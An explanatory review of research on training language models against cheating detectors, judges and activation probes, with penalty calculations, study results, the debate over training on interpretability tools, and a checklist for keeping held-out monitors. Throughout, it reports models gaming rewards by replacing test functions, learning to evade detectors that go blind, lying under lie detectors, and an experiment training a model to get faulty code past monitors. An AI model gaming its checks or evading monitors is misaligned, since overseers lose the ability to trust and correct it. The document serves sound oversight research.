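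Suppose two detectors each miss one cheat in ten. The first misses at random, so every kind of cheat has a 90 percent chance of a penalty and the model gains nothing by switching between them. The second misses every cheat of one kind and catches all the others. If the model comes to use only that kind, it earns 3.5 points each time instead of 0.8, and the detector's accuracy on cheats falls from 90 percent to zero. Training can produce this result just by reinforcing whatever earned the most, without any information about how the detector works.

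Wong and colleagues found that real detectors did lose accuracy in this way, as models learned to satisfy them without behaving better. A judge's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it would hold up. GLM 5.1 was the least accurate of four judges on the prepared examples, at 85.2 percent, just below the original judge's 85.7. But models trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4 percent of problems, compared with 12.7 percent for the original judge. More capable judges generally lost less accuracy, although the researchers want to test more of them before relying on this. Reasoning before the verdict helped the original judge but hurt GLM 5.1.

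Judges that had taken no part in training also became less accurate. In three runs where the original judge's accuracy dropped by 43 percent, that of the three other judges dropped by 30 to 34 percent. The margins of error are wide (12 to 48 percent for GLM 5.1), and stronger judges or better instructions might have done better. Still, a developer who had kept one of these judges for checking would have had a much weaker check than its initial accuracy suggested. All four judges were language models reading the same answers with the same instructions, so they probably shared many blind spots.

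### Penalty weight and problem difficulty

Lowering the weight on a measure such as a test score reduces gaming, but setting a penalty's weight too low leaves cheating profitable. The table repeats the calculation for three penalties, assuming honest attempts solve 35 percent of problems. With a perfect detector, an honest attempt earns 1.55 points.

| Size of penalty | Reward for cheating against a perfect detector | Accuracy needed with random errors |
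|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | 2.0 | No accuracy is enough |
| 3 points | 0.5 | 82.5% |
| 6 points | −2.5 | 66% |

In the experiments, light or infrequent penalties did not reduce cheating at all, and the models learned to cheat without first learning to evade the detector. Fewer runs cheated when the penalty was larger relative to the rest of the reward (a correlation of −0.65).

Wong and colleagues measured damage to the probes as *drift*, the change in a probe's score for the same text when it reads the trained model's activations instead of the original model's. Drift was also greater when the penalty made up more of the reward, although this correlation was weaker, with a magnitude of 0.24. With a 6-point penalty that grew with the probe's score, 40 percent of runs collapsed into giving only wrong answers that avoided the penalty.

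Dropping flagged answers instead of penalising them prevented all drift in the probes, but the model still cheated in some of those runs. With the judge, dropping answers brought no benefit. Even with perfect labels, dropping answers failed in four of ten runs. The labels marked a program as cheating only if it both replaced the test function and failed to solve the problem. Programs that replaced the function but also solved the problem stayed in training and earned full reward, so the model still learned to replace it. A penalty would at least have discouraged the model from writing programs that replaced the function without solving the problem.

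Training on easier problems reduced cheating without any change to the detector. With a 3-point penalty, the formula above gives a required detector accuracy of 1 − s/2, which falls as the model solves more problems. Wong and colleagues compared problem sets with starting success rates of 20, 38 and 49 percent. Without a detector, every run on the hardest set cheated, compared with 60 percent of runs on the easiest set, where cheating also began about 70 steps later on average. Models trained on the easiest set also scored 4 points higher on the final test. Doubling the length of training on that set made little difference, so the easier problems did not just delay the cheating.

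### The improved designs

Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to the medical and biography tasks. They made the detectors flag more answers, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, and used either a more capable judge with a penalty or a probe that dropped flagged answers.

In the medical task, both designs reduced wrongful agreement with patients to the level of a model trained without the flaw. The probe lowered the rate by 22 points and performance by about 1 point, while the judge lowered the rate by 23 points with no loss in performance. The probe achieved this despite being a poor classifier. On prepared examples, it caught 75 percent of the bad answers with its new threshold, up from 18 percent, but also flagged 48 percent of the acceptable ones.

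In the biography task, the better judge eliminated the cheating, which fell by 86 points. With this judge, 32 percent of claims were correct, compared with 11 percent without a detector and 49 percent in a model trained without the flaw, so preventing the exploit recovered only part of the accuracy lost to the flawed reward. The improved probe cut cheating by only 9 points. It caught 68 percent of bad examples before training but only about 30 percent of the fabrications that emerged during training. For this probe, using easier problems and dropping flagged answers made the results slightly worse.

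These results all come from one small model, and the researchers knew each loophole and could label every exploit. A developer who didn't know the loophole would find it harder to tell a good design from a bad one.

In one programming run, a sensitive probe prevented cheating completely but stopped being a reliable detector. When Wong and colleagues tested it on a stored set of cheats, the share it caught had fallen from 89 to 48 percent. This decline wasn't visible in the model's answers. Early on, the probe flagged about 60 percent of them, all honest, and by the end it flagged almost none, which looked like an improvement. If a new opportunity to cheat had appeared later, the probe would have missed about half of the cases.

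### Where training on internal signals worked

Three other studies trained models on probes and got better behaviour. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) used probes for harmful content on two models that rarely or never refused harmful requests, and probes for dishonesty on a third. Its method calculates directly how to change each of the model's weights to lower the probe's score, which gives training much more information than a penalty does.

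The models soon satisfied fixed probes completely, but their answers remained harmful. Harmful answers became much less common when the researchers refitted the probes after every training step. On a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, honesty rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single simple probe and to 0.75 with a set of them. These scores are probably slightly too high, because the researchers selected versions of the model that did well on the same 100 prompts.

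After training, the researchers fitted new probes and measured their *AUC*, the chance that a bad example scores higher than a good one, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. The new probes scored 0.85 to 0.90 for harmful content and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, nearly the same as on the original models, so training had not removed the information a probe needs.

The harmfulness scores make the improvement look cleaner than it was. At most 1 percent of the answers to harmful requests were explicit refusals, and many were broken text. One model, asked how to make a bomb, gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. The probe penalised harmful content but contained no information about what a good answer would be. The honesty experiments didn't have this problem, and the models in them openly challenged false claims.

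In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter model to correct or withdraw its own false claims. A probe scored each correction from the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the text, so the trained model could change the score only by changing what it wrote.

The complete system produced 58 percent fewer false claims than the original model. Only 10 of those points came from the trained model making fewer false claims on its own. Another 35 came from the model being more careful after the system inserted corrections into its text as it wrote, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The model made as many claims as before, so it had not simply become vaguer. The reward probes also worked just as well on the trained model's own activations.

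The same outside model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, supplied the labels for the probes and graded the results, so any mistake it makes consistently could improve the score without improving the answers, although Prasad and colleagues also audited samples by hand. They think the frozen copy made it easier to learn the behaviour than to satisfy the probe in some other way, but they acknowledge that further training might reverse this.

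Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, used a probe only to choose training examples. A small model generated five replies to each hostile comment. The researchers paired the reply the probe rated least toxic with the one it rated most toxic, and trained the model to prefer the first. They compared this with training on pairs chosen by an ordinary text classifier. Before training, the model's toxicity rate was 0.23.

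| What chose the pairs | Toxic replies afterwards | AUC of held-out probes | AUC of newly fitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 0.11 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| One probe | 0.14 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Ten probes | 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Surprisingly, training on the text classifier weakened the probes more than training on probes did. Wehner and Fritz suggest that a model has to preserve the features a probe reads in order to learn the probe's preferences. They ran each setting only once and measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so the difference between 0.11 and 0.14 is three replies. But the result suggests that a probe may stop working even if it is kept out of training.

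### What could explain the difference

No single experiment explains why these methods worked when the penalties in the programming task mostly failed. The studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Use of the detector | What the probe read | Did anything else reward the bad behaviour? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, programming | Penalty | The model in training | Yes | Most runs cheated |
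| *Alignment via Training Against Probes*, fixed probes | Direct adjustment of weights | The model in training | No | Little real improvement |
| *Alignment via Training Against Probes*, refitted probes | Direct adjustment of weights | The model in training | No | Less harm, more honesty |
| Prasad and colleagues | Reward | A frozen copy | No | Fewer false claims |
| Wehner and Fritz | Choice of examples | The original model | No | Fewer toxic replies |

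Competition from another reward is a likely explanation. In the programming task, a cheat that avoided the penalty earned 3 points for passing the tests. In the studies that succeeded, nothing rewarded toxic replies or false claims, so the model lost no reward by behaving better. A second experiment by Wehner and Fritz supports this, although it also changed the training method. They trained the model to imitate toxic comments while using a probe to penalise toxicity. The toxicity rate rose to 0.35, hardly better than the 0.38 without the probe.

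Competition cannot be the whole explanation, because fixed probes failed even without it. Without competition, refitting the probes made the difference with everything else held equal, so refitting is the best-supported factor in the table. A frozen copy may have a similar effect with less compute, because it prevents the model from changing the activations that the probe reads.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* reports that, in experiments by the research group FAR, models lied more than 85 percent of the time after reinforcement learning with a lie detector that caught fewer than about 70 percent of lies. They lied less than 25 percent of the time when the detector caught more than about 80 percent, when a strong KL penalty kept them close to an honest base model, or when they learned from a fixed set of examples. The essay also cites Kaufmann and colleagues, who classify rewards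 for written reasoning by whether they support, conflict with or have no bearing on the reward for the final answer. They found that only conflicting rewards made the reasoning less useful for monitoring.

### The debate over training on detectors

Critics argue that this kind of training removes the evidence a developer most needs. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability". In 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability tools (tools for reading what happens inside a network) "the most forbidden technique". On this view, developers should train only on a model's final output and use its reasoning and activations only to find out what it is doing. John Wentworth objects even to training on ratings of the output, because that also rewards bad behaviour that looks good.

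Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, replies that all training uses some proxy for good behaviour, and sees no reason in principle to allow training on outputs but forbid training on activations. Activations might also reveal things that outputs cannot, such as whether a model behaved well only because it was being observed. Nanda, who also co-authored the programming study, argues that a detector doesn't have to withstand every possible attack. Training tends to produce whatever is easiest to learn, so evading the detector only has to be harder to learn than the desired behaviour.

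Goodfire, where Prasad and colleagues work, has the more ambitious goal of using interpretability tools to shape what a model learns from each piece of training data. It calls this "intentional design".

Bronson Schoen replies to Nanda that the objection is about keeping a held-out detector. Developers who train on behaviour can still check the reasoning behind it, and then the activations behind the reasoning, but if they train on the activations they have nothing further back to check. Schoen also expects AI companies to adopt any useful technique unless somebody has already shown that it hides misbehaviour, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Nanda responds that activations can support many kinds of detector, and some may still work when others fail. He also doubts that interpretability tools are reliable enough yet to be an important check.

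The two sides partly disagree about facts that experiments can settle. Nanda worried that repeatedly refitting a probe would improve the training but leave the model hard to probe. In the September 2026 study, refitting did improve the training, but new probes still worked afterwards, which is evidence against Nanda's worry for those models and that amount of training. The result doesn't resolve Schoen's concern, because the new probes needed labelled examples of harmful and dishonest text, and a developer may have no examples of the misbehaviour that a model has learned to hide.

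Using several detectors together may also help. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes an Anthropic experiment that trained a model to get faulty code past monitors. Reasoning helped the model get past a monitor of its code alone or its reasoning alone, but not both together. The essay therefore favours training on some detectors, provided they are strong and varied, and keeping others for checking. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, adds that ordinary training already includes many partial measures of alignment, and that what a developer leaves out of training determines how well anyone can measure alignment later.

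The evidence so far doesn't justify either banning training on detectors completely or doing it routinely. Where cheating earns a high reward, a penalty based on a weak, fixed detector is unlikely to work. The case for training on a detector is stronger when nothing else rewards the bad behaviour, the developer refits the detector or runs it on a frozen copy of the model, and a different kind of check is kept out of training.

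### Splitting and testing the measures

A developer preparing a training run could proceed as follows:

1. Fix known loopholes first. Repairing the test function removes that cheat without using up a detector.
2. List every available measure with what it reads, which model it relies on and where its labels came from. Then test whether the measures make the same mistakes. If two detectors each miss 20 of 100 known cheats, they should both miss about 4 if their errors are independent. If they both miss 18, holding one of them out adds little.
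3. Divide the measures by group, so that detectors with similar mistakes end up on the same side. Four judges that read the same answers belong together. It is usually sensible to train on measures of the final result and hold out those that read reasoning or activations, along with some expert review.
4. Use the detector as lightly as the problem allows. If watching is not enough, estimate from the share of cheats caught and the share of honest answers flagged whether a penalty would make cheating unprofitable. If it would not, improve the detector or use easier problems before raising the penalty.
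5. Rehearse on a small model with a loophole left open on purpose. Train on the chosen measures and record how much accuracy the held-out ones lose on the cheating that develops.
6. Before the real run, store a labelled set of good and bad answers. At intervals, pass them through the current model and check whether the held-out probes still separate them. With 100 stored cheats, a fall from 89 to 48 percent is far too large to be chance.
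7. Test judges on new answers, because a judge that reads only text will give a stored answer much the same score however the model has changed. Have people examine a random sample of answers that no detector flagged. If 300 of them contain no cheating, the true rate among unflagged answers is probably below 1 percent.
8. After training, fit a new probe on fresh examples from the trained model. If it works and the old one doesn't, replace the old one. If neither works, stop relying on probes for that behaviour.
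9. Limit how often the held-out results influence decisions, and keep at least one measure unused until the final one.
10. If a held-out measure finds a problem, look for the cause, change the task or the data, and retrain from a version saved before the problem began. Adding the measure to the reward may remove the warning without removing the problem, and the developer would then need a new measure to find out which had happened.
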